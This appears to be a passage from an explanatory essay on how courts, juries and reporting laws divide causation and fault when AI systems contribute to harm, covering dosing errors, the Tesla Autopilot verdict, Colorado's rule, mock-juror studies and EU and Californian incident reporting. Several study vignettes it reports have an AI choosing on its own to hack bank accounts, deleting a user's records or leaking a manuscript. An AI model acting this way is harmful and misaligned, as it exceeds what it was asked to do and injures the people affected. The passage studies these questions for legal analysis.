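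Ordinary speech gives some support to the idea that causation comes in degrees. Hart and Honoré, whom Ferey and Dehez quote, observed that people often say one thing was mostly caused by another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several legal doctrines that seem to assume degrees of causation, including the notion that an act's causal influence fades over distance and time.

Sceptics reply that nobody can measure degrees of causation. The French jurist Boris Starck wrote in 1970 that there is no conceivable criterion for evaluating the causal influence of several factors that together produced a harm. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio has also questioned whether one thing can be more of a cause than another.

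The second dose case supports the sceptics, because reasonable formulas give different answers. The Shapley value gives the model's suggestion 2/3 of the responsibility. The Banzhaf index, which counts the groups in which each condition is decisive, gives it 3/5. Scaling the degrees of responsibility to add up to 1 gives it 1/2. On a loss of $900,000, those shares are $600,000, $540,000 and $450,000, and no fact about the ward shows which is right. In the first dose case, all three formulas give equal shares, so they would not help a court that wanted to treat the parties differently.

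Someone who believes in degrees could look at quantities instead. Ferey and Dehez imagine three firms that poison a salmon pond. The first pours in 50 units of a chemical and the others 30 each, and the fish die if the total exceeds 75. The first firm is necessary and either of the others is enough to complete the harm, as in the second dose case, so its share of the loss under the Shapley value is 2/3, although it supplied only 45% of the chemical. If the fish could survive up to 105 units, all three firms would be necessary and each would owe a third. Dividing the loss in proportion to quantity is simpler and arguably fairer in both versions, but it requires a common unit, and a wrong suggestion and a disabled check don't have one.

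Probability may seem to offer a common unit for comparing causes, since we can ask how much each one raised the risk. Suppose the model gets 1 dose in 1,000 wrong, the nurse enters 90% of the wrong doses, and the check is off on 1 day in 100. A wrong suggestion raises the chance of injury from 0 to 0.9%, while a disabled check raises it from 0 to 0.09%. By this measure, the suggestion contributed ten times as much as the disabled check.

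Suppose that the hospital leaves the check off every other day. A disabled check still raises the risk to 0.09%, but a wrong suggestion now raises it to 45%, which is 500 times as high. The hospital's relative contribution has shrunk because it neglects the check more often, and no court should accept a measure that rewards habitual carelessness in this way.

Degrees of causation make the most sense when the parties contributed different amounts of the same thing, such as a chemical. They are little help in a typical AI incident, where one party supplied a faulty output, another relied on it and a third failed to catch it.

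### What courts compare instead

American courts usually let a jury decide each party's percentage of responsibility. The 2000 apportionment volume of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* lists two factors for jurors to consider. The first is the nature of each party's risky conduct, including how unreasonable it was and whether the party knew about the risk, ignored it or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm, which depends partly on how remote the connection was, when each party acted, and how closely the harm matched the risk the party created.

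According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strength of the causal connection is particularly important when liability does not depend on fault. If jurors compared carelessness to divide a loss between a careless hospital and a careful developer whose model was defective, the developer would pay nothing.

Percentages of responsibility have to be assigned to people or organisations. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant or compensate anyone. A formula can assign a third of the responsibility to the model's suggestion, but a court still has to decide whether the developer or the hospital is liable for that third.

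In the first dose case, a jury might assign 50% of the responsibility to the hospital, 30% to the developer and 20% to the nurse. The hospital left the check off for a week and told nobody. The developer skipped a test that would have exposed the error, but it could reasonably expect hospitals to have their own checks. The nurse could have questioned a tenfold dose but was following the ward's routine. Another jury could hear the same evidence and choose 40%, 40% and 20%, and it would be hard to say which jury was wrong.

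Economists have tried to bring these judgements into the Shapley value. The *Restatement* first divides a loss by causation, where parts of it have different causes, and then by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that a *weighted* Shapley value corresponds to this process. It accounts for each party's causal role and gives each party a weight, which can represent how badly that party behaved.

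When every party was necessary, however, the weighted shares are proportional to the weights. If we enter 50, 30 and 20 for the first dose case, we get 50%, 30% and 20% back. The formula is more informative in the second dose case. If we consider each nurse twice as blameworthy as the developer, the developer's share falls from 67% to about 47%, and each nurse's rises from 17% to about 27%.

In *How to Share Joint Liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2024) call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it. In game theory, this means that no group pays more than the harm its absence would have prevented. In the first dose case, this condition rules out no division of the damages, since the absence of any party would have prevented the whole injury. Even a judgment that charged the nurse the full $900,000 would be acceptable. If that seems unfair, the objection must be based on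 her conduct rather than on causation.

### From percentages to money

How much the patient can collect from each defendant depends on the liability rule as well as the percentages. Under *several liability*, also called proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the patient can collect the whole sum from any defendant, who can then try to recover the other defendants' shares from them. The table divides the $900,000 loss at 50% for the hospital, 30% for the developer and 20% for the nurse, and leaves out the rule that a hospital usually has to pay for its nurses' mistakes.

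| Who has money? | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | The patient gets $900,000: $450,000 from the hospital, $270,000 from the developer and $180,000 from the nurse | The patient gets $900,000, and the defendants end up with the same shares once they have settled among themselves |
| The hospital and the developer | The patient gets $720,000 | The patient gets $900,000, because the hospital and the developer cover the nurse's $180,000 |
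| Only the developer | The patient gets $270,000 | The patient gets $900,000, all of it from the developer |

The choice between several liability and joint and several liability matters only when a responsible party cannot pay or the patient cannot sue them. The patient then bears that party's share under several liability, while the remaining defendants bear it under joint and several liability. Joint and several liability fits necessary causes better because each defendant's conduct was necessary for the whole injury, not just part of it. The EU's new directive on defective products likewise does not let a developer pay less because someone else contributed to the injury.

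Defendants object that the rule can make a minor wrongdoer pay for a major one. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss for which a wealthy defendant is 1% at fault, a poor defendant 98% and the victim 1%. The wealthy defendant may have to pay $99,000. This is unfair, but the alternative leaves almost all of the loss with a victim who was no more at fault than that defendant.

Some states compromise by imposing joint and several liability only on a defendant whose share reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. In the dose case, the hospital owes at most $450,000 if the threshold is 51%. If the jury moves one percentage point from the developer to the hospital, the hospital may have to pay the full $900,000.

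The injured person may also have been careless. Under the old rule of *contributory negligence*, which a few American states keep, any fault by the claimant defeats the claim. Most states have replaced it with *comparative fault*, which reduces the award by the claimant's percentage of fault. Many of these states award nothing once that percentage reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state.

Suppose someone at home asks a chatbot for a dose, takes ten times too much despite obvious signs that the answer is wrong, and suffers a $900,000 loss. The developer is the only defendant.

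| User's share of fault | Contributory negligence | Comparative fault, no bar | Comparative fault, 50% bar | Comparative fault, 51% bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $810,000 | $810,000 | $810,000 |
| 49% | $0 | $459,000 | $459,000 | $459,000 |
| 50% | $0 | $450,000 | $0 | $450,000 |
| 51% | $0 | $441,000 | $0 | $0 |

Under a 50% bar, a plaintiff found 49% at fault recovers $459,000 more than one found 50% at fault. No one can measure fault that precisely, so the money depends on a percentage that jurors could easily have set slightly higher or lower. Researchers have tested on mock jurors whether people adjust their percentages when they know about these cutoffs. The bars matter more for chatbots than for hospital systems, because the person who relied on the chatbot is often the person it harmed.

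### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In 2025, a Miami jury had to divide responsibility for a fatal crash between a driver and a carmaker. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and had bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

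Tesla argued that the driver, not Autopilot, was to blame. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that this strategy had sometimes worked before. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. But that driver was among the people suing, whereas Benavides and Angulo had no part in driving the car. Before their case went to trial, the judge largely rejected Tesla's argument and held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective.

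In August 2025, the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and, as Fintool reports, 67% on McGee. It found that Tesla owed $43 million in *compensatory damages*, which cover the victims' losses, and $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek (2026).

The $43 million is Tesla's share of the losses, which implies a total of about $130 million. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most such cases in 2006, so Tesla does not have to cover McGee's share of about $87 million. In a state that had kept joint and several liability, the victims could have collected the full amount from Tesla.

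If the jury was right that the defect caused the crash, McGee's inattention and the defect were probably both necessary, and each would have had a Shapley value of one half. The jury evidently thought that McGee had behaved worse. Yet Tesla owes nearly three times his share, because it owes all of the punitive damages. A defendant's percentage of fault can therefore be a poor guide to what it pays.

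Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that the result defied Florida law and common sense. Tesla also complained that the jury had heard about statements its chief executive, Elon Musk, had made about Autopilot. Judge Beth Bloom rejected the motion in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

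The case then went to a federal appeals court. In July 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Technology, 2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to void the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argued that the trial court had failed to apply a limit in Florida law and that excessive punitive damages discourage useful inventions.

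Whether the $200 million in punitive damages exceeds a three-to-one limit depends on whether the court compares it with Tesla's share of the losses or with the total. It is about 4.7 times Tesla's share and about 1.5 times the total. If the court used Tesla's share, the punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and Tesla's total bill to about $172 million.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

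Developers and deployers can often divide a loss between themselves by contract, so Nguyen and colleagues regard the division as mostly a matter for contract law. However, a large developer may be able to make a small deployer accept terms that shift the entire loss onto the deployer.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when someone sues under the state's anti-discrimination laws over a decision that an automated system "materially influenced". The governor approved the bill on 14 May 2026, and it covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and education.

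Suppose a landlord rejects a tenant because of a biased score from a screening system, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault for a $100,000 loss to the developer and 40% to the landlord. The developer's share is $60,000. A clause in their contract requiring the landlord to cover that share would be void, although either firm could still buy insurance. The act creates no new joint and several liability, but it preserves any that existing law allows.

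The developer is liable under this section only if the landlord used the system in a way that the developer had intended, advertised, documented or agreed to. If the landlord screened tenants with a tool meant for sorting maintenance requests, the developer would owe nothing under it. This resembles the usual legal limit on the scope of liability, except that the limit depends largely on the developer's own documents and marketing. A developer might respond by defining its products' intended uses very narrowly, but its advertising and contracts would count against it if they promised more.

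The material influence test is also looser than the but-for test in one respect. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, but under the act it can do so by ranking, scoring or otherwise "meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision. A tenant might therefore meet the test without proving that the landlord would have accepted the application if the score had been fair, though the anti-discrimination law the tenant sues under may still require that proof.

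The act does not define relative fault, so Colorado courts will have to decide what to compare. The *Restatement*'s two factors are the natural place to start. In the case of the biased score, a court applying them would consider whether the developer had tested the system for bias, what it had told the landlord about the system's limits, and whether the landlord ever looked beyond the score. The act should make some of this easier to establish, because it requires developers to describe a system's known limitations to deployers and requires both to keep records for at least three years.

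The rule would not apply to the overdose because the overdose did not involve discrimination. It also divides fault only between developers and deployers, and does not mention the employee who acted on the output. In a discrimination case structured like the first dose case, a court would have to decide whether to assign the employer the 20% of fault that a jury might have assigned to the nurse.

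## How do people divide cause and blame when asked?

When a jury assigns 50% of the responsibility to a hospital and 30% to a developer, it relies on ordinary people's sense of who caused what and who behaved badly. Psychologists study that sense by asking people to read short stories and rate everyone involved. Their results suggest that people consider more than whether something was necessary when they pick out a cause, and that details that should not matter can change their answers.

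Breaking a rule has a well-established effect on how people judge causes. When two people must both act for something to happen and one of them breaks a rule, people rate the rule-breaker as more of a cause. They rate the other person as less of a cause, although that person did nothing different. *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2019) calls this reduction *causal supersession*. *Causal Supersession* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues) illustrates it with *Carter v. Towne*, an 1870 case in which a man sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid the gunpowder where they knew the child could reach it, and the court held that their conduct relieved the seller of liability.

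Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, explain such effects by the alternatives people imagine. We readily imagine a rule-breaker behaving properly, so we judge a rule-breaking act mainly by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. If both acts were necessary, the outcome would not have happened, so the rule-breaking act seems a strong cause. In the first dose case, this would draw attention to whoever left the pharmacy check off and away from a nurse who followed written instructions, although both people's acts were necessary.

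The theory predicts the opposite when either act alone would have been enough, as with Ana's order and Ben's. If Ana had no permission to enter orders, people imagine the case without her order, see that Ben's still injures the patient, and rate Ana as *less* of a cause than if she had been permitted to enter it. Two experiments confirmed this. A jury that reasoned this way would be lenient to a rule-breaker merely because someone else made the same mistake.

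### An AI that hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on people in Britain and the United States. In the basic story, Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides to hack hundreds of bank accounts, which costs the bank and its customers millions of dollars. Participants rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution, which is a but-for question. Each party had its own scales, so a high rating for one did not force a low rating for the other.

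In Study 1, 50 people rated the AI as much more of a cause than Brown (80.4 against 42.2) and blamed it more (78.4 against 45). They also thought it more necessary, putting the likelihood of the losses at 16.1 without the AI and 38.3 without Brown. Their causal ratings might therefore have reflected only necessity.

Study 2 separated the two. About 160 people each read one of three versions, which differed in how much the AI decided for itself.

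| What the AI chose | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Likelihood without AI | Likelihood without user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because Brown told it to hack the bank | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 | 21.8 | 24.0 |
| The means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 | 19.0 | 41.0 |
| The goal and the means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 | 29.1 | 48.3 |

When Brown ordered the hacking, people judged him and the AI about equally necessary, but rated him 20 points higher as a cause and nearly 40 points higher on blame. Necessity cannot explain these gaps, so it is more likely that people responded to Brown intending the crime and choosing it freely, while the AI followed his order. The wording may also account for part of the difference, since only this version called Brown "malicious".

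In the other two versions, people rated the party that chose to hack the bank as the main cause, even though that party was software. They treated the AI's choice much as Hart and Honoré treated a free human act. Jurors may therefore be open to the argument that the AI did it alone, even where a law such as California's AB 316 stops lawyers from making it.

### Changing the cast

Study 3 reversed the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The table compares the causal ratings for each role in Studies 2 and 3.

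| Role | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| Hacks the bank on those orders | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Asks only for money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
| Chooses to hack the bank and does it | 92.7 | 79.5 |

People rated the human 13 to 26 points higher than the AI in every role, although but-for ratings for the human and the AI in the same role did not differ significantly. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous, and so less able to refuse an order. The comparison is imperfect because they recruited the two groups of participants separately, and because the new story called the AI that ordered the hacking "rogue". That word should have raised the AI's rating, but the rating was still lower than the human's.

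In Study 4, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the scenario. In one version, Brown ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI after finding in its own tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks.

| Party | Cause | Blame | Likelihood of the losses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 85.7 | 87.5 | 58.8 |
| AI | 54.3 | 49.2 | 23.8 |
| Developer | 77.9 | 77.8 | 28.7 |

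Here people gave the highest causal rating to the party they considered least necessary for the outcome. They may have thought that somebody else would have asked such a system to rob a bank if Brown had not. An investigator who asked these people only "who caused it?" would have learned very little about what would have prevented it.

In the other version, Brown asked only for money and went grocery shopping while the AI worked, and the developer had not tested the system properly. People rated the developer's causal role at 81.8, the AI's at 73.3 and Brown's at 38.1. They thought a developer that had not tested properly was less able to foresee the harm than one that had ignored test results (61.7 against 80.8), but they blamed the two equally.

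Study 5 described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, people rated the tool at 78.4 as a cause, the language model at 68.7 and Brown at 25.0. Brown's rating was 50.9 in Study 2, where he did exactly the same thing.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that bringing in a developer or splitting the AI in two makes the user seem less of a cause. Their evidence is stronger for splitting the AI. Study 2's story mentioned that Brown wanted the money for his political campaign, but the stories in Studies 4 and 5 did not, so Study 1, which also left out the campaign, is a fairer comparison. Brown's rating was 42.2 in Study 1. The drop to 25.0 with a divided AI is still large, but the drop to 38.1 with a developer is small enough to be due to chance.

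All five studies used variations on one dramatic crime, and the participants answered alone, without hearing lawyers or evidence. The exact ratings would surely differ in cases involving a wrong dose or a lost photo album.

### The person next to the machine

Other experiments find that people shift responsibility towards the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which a total of about 1,800 people considered a two-member team that processed bank loans. An audit had found that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing showed which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider. They gave a human employee 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI than when it was another human.

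This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the employee. In the first study, they took 47.8 points of responsibility alongside an AI and 40.8 alongside a colleague. They still put slightly more than half on the AI, so they did not excuse it. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance, but the result appeared in every study.

These findings are compatible with Carro and Lagnado's. People knew that the AI had chosen the crime in the bank story, but in the loan story they did not know who had erred and seem to have assumed that the human had more freedom to question or overrule the result. In one study, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect.

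Earlier research is just as mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. Carro and Lagnado cite work on health care in which people rated humans and AI similarly. When researchers asked who should pay for harm done by machines, people named both developers and users but expected developers to pay more. People probably have no general tendency to blame the human or the machine, because blame depends so much on who had a choice and on what the story leaves out.

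The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a recurring pattern in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so lowering the nose set the warning off again. American headlines concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this plane.

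Elish found something similar in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, partly because the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error" in a headline. By contrast, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and that months of inquiry had passed before the story became public.

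Case studies cannot show how common moral crumple zones are, and Elish writes about public perceptions, not legal liability. In Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, Brown left the AI unsupervised although its developer expected users to watch it, yet his blame rating was only 36.4, against 82.2 for the developer. This suggests that being close to the machine is not enough to attract much blame. The pattern may depend on whether the person's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, as it was for the pilots and the operator of the Uber test car in Tempe. If so, the nurse in the dose case would be more exposed to blame than someone using a chatbot at home.

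### Where does the AI's share of the blame go?

An AI system cannot be a defendant, so a juror who blames one has to assign that blame elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues tested how 199 American mock jurors do this. Each juror considered two of four invented cases, all involving a $100,000 loss. In the first, a fan's cloned recordings of an influencer's voice helped a scammer stage a fake kidnapping. In the second, a man with a kidney condition followed both an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast. In the third, a chatbot leaked an unpublished novel that an editor had uploaded. In the fourth, an AI system deleted a shopkeeper's records from a server he shared with a neighbour.

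Participants first learned that legal fault means carelessness that was necessary for the harm and could foreseeably lead to it. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. They did so most often for the leaked novel and the deleted records, where the deployer had helped cause the harm. Blaming the AI was almost unrelated to how much participants thought the AI systems they used could plan or feel.

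Next, the researchers told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. Three participants had originally divided the fault for the leaked novel in the same way, giving the AI 15%, but they removed it in different ways.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | | |
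| Participant 1 | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 | −7.9 |
| Participant 2 | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 | 0.1 |
| Participant 3 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 | 17.1 |

*Absolute leakage* is the total increase in the victim's and the user's shares. It is zero if the deployer absorbs all of the AI's fault, as with Participant 1. Participant 2 moved 2 points to the victim and 6 to the user. Participant 3 moved 25 points to the victim and user, more than the AI's original share, because the deployer's share also fell by 10.

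*Proportional leakage* uses a less strict standard. If the AI's share was *a*, each remaining share *s* should become 100*s*/(100 − *a*), which keeps the other parties' shares in the same ratio. Here the shares become about 11.8%, 47.1% and 41.2%. Participant 2 gave almost exactly these shares. Participant 3 gave the victim and the user 17.1 points more than this standard would, and Participant 1 gave them 7.9 points less. American courts commonly use the same arithmetic when a defendant at fault cannot pay.

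Of the 97 divisions in which the AI had received some of the fault, 71 showed absolute leakage: 23 to the victim alone, 31 to the user alone and 17 to both. The formula for proportional leakage did not apply to the two divisions in which the AI had received all of the fault. Of the other 95, 26 showed proportional leakage. These counts ignore differences of up to one point or a tenth of the AI's share, whichever is larger.

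If each defendant paid only its own share and the user had no money, the novel's author would collect $55,000 under the shares Participant 1 assigned, $47,000 under Participant 2's and $30,000 under Participant 3's.

The figure of 71 shows a problem only if the deployer should answer for everything its AI system does. Nguyen and colleagues do not endorse that view, but they note that employers answer for their employees' wrongs and manufacturers for their defective products. The 26 cases are harder to defend, because removing the AI from the list gave nobody a reason to think worse of the victim. Some participants may just have changed their minds, which the study can't rule out because no comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list. But participants could see their earlier answers, so they probably did not change them by accident.

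### Do mock jurors bend the facts to change the damages?

In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how their fault percentages would determine payments, and a calculator showed the result as they typed. Some learned only rules under which payments change gradually. Others learned a rule with a cutoff, such as one that gives the victim nothing at 50% fault. Nguyen and colleagues expected some people to adjust their percentages so that the victim would be paid.

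Only 10 of 258 divisions of fault crossed the cutoff among participants who learned a rule with one, compared with 3 of 131 in the other group. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, but with all four rules combined, the share of results on the victim's side of the cutoff rose by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 7.6).

The participants who moved a share across a cutoff did not mention the money. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, where the deployer could owe the whole award. This participant explained the change by assuming that the deployer had led the user to think the manuscript would be safe, which the story does not say. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before.

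Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could safely impose joint and several liability on anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. This would help when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not in the 23 cases in which it shifted only to the victim. A judge might prevent more of these shifts by telling jurors at the start who is responsible for the AI's output, but the experiment did not test this instruction.

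The evidence that jurors would not abuse the new rule is also weak. Many participants had not placed the fault near a cutoff, all of them decided alone, and no real victim stood to lose anything. Nguyen and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a study of real verdicts. Juries were less likely to put a victim's share of the fault above 50% in states where doing so would leave the victim with no compensation, although other differences between the states might explain this.

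### Is lay judgement a bias or a guide?

Knobe and Shapiro, in *Proximate Cause Explained*, connect this research to an old legal dispute. Legal formalists hold that proximate cause is the ordinary concept of a cause, and so a matter of fact. Legal realists hold that it is a disguised judgement about who should be responsible. Knobe and Shapiro think the experiments let us combine the two views. The law may well use the ordinary concept, but that concept already depends partly on whether people broke rules.

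If so, jurors can properly consider intention and rule-breaking when they decide whether a harm falls within the scope of liability, but not when they decide whether the harm would have happened anyway, which does not depend on fault. When jurors assign percentages using the *Restatement*'s two factors, they may also count bad behaviour twice against the same party if it makes the causal connection look stronger.

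Some influences on these judgments are hard to justify for any legal purpose, such as when a user's part in a crime seems smaller because an engineer describes the AI as two components. An investigator can guard against this by settling the list of parties and components before asking anyone for an opinion, and by showing some reviewers a version that describes the system as a whole. The investigator should also leave words such as "rogue", "malicious" and "decided" out of the summary unless the evidence supports them. It also helps to ask the but-for question about each party separately, before anyone discusses fault, and to ask who was responsible for the AI's output instead of listing the AI as a culprit.

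Ordinary people are better at ranking parties by fault than at assigning each one a percentage. Nguyen and colleagues used participants' answers about whether each party should and could have prevented the harm to predict which of two parties they would assign more fault. The party with more of these factors received at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% expected by chance. But when two parties had the same factors, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% expected by chance. A court therefore has some reason to trust a jury's finding that the hospital was more at fault than the developer, but much less reason to trust the exact percentages.

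## Which harms must be reported?

The causal wording of a reporting law largely determines which harms a government hears about, because the developer applies the legal test to itself and an authority that receives no report may never learn that there was anything to check. While a jury may have weeks to decide who caused an injury, a developer with a duty to report one often has 15 days or less, and has to decide before anyone has re-run the model or studied the nurse's past orders.

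Laws requiring AI incident reports are new. Wei and Heim found that in July 2025 only China and the European Union required such reports for general-purpose AI. California passed its law, SB 53, that September, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

| Regime | Causal wording | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm | Yes | None, because it imposes no duty |
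| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An incident or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" serious harm | Yes | 15 days, but 10 after a death and 2 for critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | The same | Yes under the act, but a voluntary code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay", which the code turns into 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | "Results in", "resulting from", "causing" and "materially contribute" | Yes, except for some deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
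| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially California's | The same | 72 hours |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has the broadest definition. Under it, an AI incident is any event or series of events in which harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property, results directly or indirectly from the way people developed or used "one or more AI systems", or from a malfunction. A *serious* incident involves a death or similarly grave harm. An event that could have led to harm but did not is an *AI hazard*. The overdose in the first dose case is therefore an incident. If the same model suggests the same wrong dose across town but a pharmacy check stops it, that is only a hazard.

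### The EU's rule for high-risk systems

One of the AI Act's two reporting duties, in Article 73, covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applications, score borrowers or serve as medical devices. Their providers, usually the developers, must report an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

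The Commission published guidance on this duty for comment in September 2025. Under *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, an incident is causal if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. This is the but-for test applied to a fairly detailed description of the harm. Assuming the dosing model is in scope, the test runs as follows.

1. *Was there an incident or malfunction?* Yes. A malfunction includes any failure to perform as intended, and a tenfold error is one.
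2. *Was the harm serious?* Yes, if the overdose lengthened the patient's stay in hospital, which is enough under the draft.
3. *Was the error necessary?* Yes. With a suggestion of 5 milligrams, the patient would have been unharmed.
4. *Does the nurse's part matter?* No, because the link can be indirect. One of the draft's examples is a system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.
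5. *Was the incident due to an unexpected error by a user?* If so, the draft excludes it.

The exclusion for user errors is the hardest part to apply. The nurse's entry was predictable, since she had left the model's figure unchanged in 398 of her last 400 orders. The draft also gives the example of a doctor who misses an illness because a system wrongly classed the patient as low risk, so ordinary reliance on a bad output does not remove the duty to report. The developer has a better argument about the pharmacy check, because it may not have expected a hospital to leave one switched off for a week.

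That argument exposes a flaw in the wording. The overdose was due to both the disabled check and the wrong suggestion, since each was necessary. If one unexpected human error is enough to exclude an incident, the developer can avoid reporting a tenfold error because someone else also made a mistake. This is the plea of insufficiency again, and it could do more harm here than in court because the same model may be suggesting the same dose elsewhere. The Commission could fix the wording by excluding an incident for user error only when that error would have caused the harm even if the system had worked properly.

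The phrase "in its concrete form", which German criminal lawyers also use, makes the test easier to meet. Even if the patient would have had a milder injury without the suggestion, the suggestion was necessary for the injury she actually had. Almost anything can count as necessary for an injury described in enough detail, as Wright's pink suspenders example shows. But this is a smaller problem for reporting than for liability, because a needless report means some paperwork for a developer that could lose millions from a needless finding of liability.

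The draft also has no equivalent of the scope of liability. The head injury from the falling hospital ceiling would seem to count as an indirect result of the overdose. The requirement of an incident or malfunction partly serves as a scope test, because it excludes harms to which a properly working system contributed, but it may exclude too much. A search ranking that works as designed and promotes vaccine misinformation has arguably not malfunctioned, though it would fall under the OECD's definition, which includes harm from a system's "use".

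Harms with two sufficient causes are a bigger problem. Suppose a hospital runs dosing models from two developers, both wrongly suggest 50 milligrams, and the ordering system accepts a figure from either. Neither error was necessary for the harm, so each developer could conclude that it has nothing to report, although both errors contributed under the NESS test. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the draft for focusing on single-agent failures and assuming that each incident has one cause. The OECD's phrase "one or more AI systems" fits such cases better.

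The developer of a dosing model will probably not have to report the overdose under Article 73. If the model is a medical device, the article requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and the EU's separate medical device rules cover injuries.

The duty to report also has little practical effect so far. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission expected the duty to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments from July 2026, then postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the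 market by those dates will be covered only if their design changes significantly. The amendments did not change the definition of a serious incident. The Commission took comments on its draft guidance until 7 November 2025, so a final text may differ.

### General-purpose models and the attack on Hugging Face

The act's other duty, in Article 55, has applied since August 2025. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Both duties use the same definition of a serious incident.

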